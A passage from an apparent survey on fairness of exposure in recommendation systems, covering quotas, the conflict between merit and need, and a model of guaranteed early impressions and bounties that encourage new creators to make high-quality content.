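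Quotas need no merit function and are easy to check. But they don't account for differences in merit, and once a system has met them, it can give all the remaining displays to the best arm. Sharma, Jain and Dhamal add that the right quotas are hard to determine and mean little when there are many arms. On a page with one place and 10,000 songs, an equal quota for every song can't exceed 0.01% of the displays.

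Merit and need can also conflict. Suppose 100 equally good singers share 100,000 displays a month, and any singer who gets fewer than 2,000 in a month leaves for good. Dividing by merit gives each singer 1,000, so all of them leave. Giving 2,000 each to 50 singers would keep those 50, but the other 50, who are just as good, would leave. Rotating the displays between the two groups would not help, because the second group would be gone after the first month.

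Dividing exposure by need can also favour the more expensive provider. In the evenly split example, provider 2 gets 60 displays and provider 1 gets 40, although users like them equally. This is the best outcome for users, but provider 1 could reasonably object that it gets less exposure because its costs are lower.

### Exposure for new creators

New creators need exposure before the platform has any evidence of their merit. The bandits described so far also treat merit as fixed, but creators can decide how much work to put into a first video. They have little reason to make it good if they expect nobody to see it.

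Nguyen (2025), in *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic*, models this decision. A creator chooses a quality, which is the chance that a viewer will respond, and higher quality costs more effort. The platform then does four things:

- It guarantees the creator a number of early impressions.
- It announces a bar, which is the number of responses the creator must get from those impressions.
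- It gives creators who reach the bar more exposure afterwards.
- It can also pay them a single bounty.

The bar motivates creators only if extra quality clearly raises their chance of passing. Suppose the platform guarantees 100 impressions. If the bar is 10 responses, a creator whose quality is 8% passes 28% of the time, and one who works harder and reaches 12% passes 77% of the time. If the bar is 20, both pass less than 2% of the time, and if it is 3, both pass about 99% of the time, so the extra work changes little in either case.

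Nguyen draws three further conclusions from the model:

- *Early impressions.* For a fixed number of guaranteed impressions, the platform should provide them as soon as possible. Later exposure counts for less in the creator's decision.
- *The size of the bounty.* Creators usually receive only part of the revenue from their work, so they put in less effort than would be best for the platform. The right bounty can make up for this exactly.
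- *Impressions and cash.* A platform with limited amounts of both should balance them so that the last impression and the last dollar each add as much as they cost.

The guarantee in this model is temporary, unlike a quota or a subsidy, and is meant to reward effort. It also fills a gap in the model by Chen, Li and Preuss, which assumes the platform knows how good each piece of content is without testing it. But Nguyen's main model assumes that the platform records viewers' true responses. A published bar with a cash payment would invite fake clicks, and a creator who needs 10 responses would not have to fake many. Nguyen did not fit the model to data, so it does not show how strongly real creators would respond to guaranteed early exposure.
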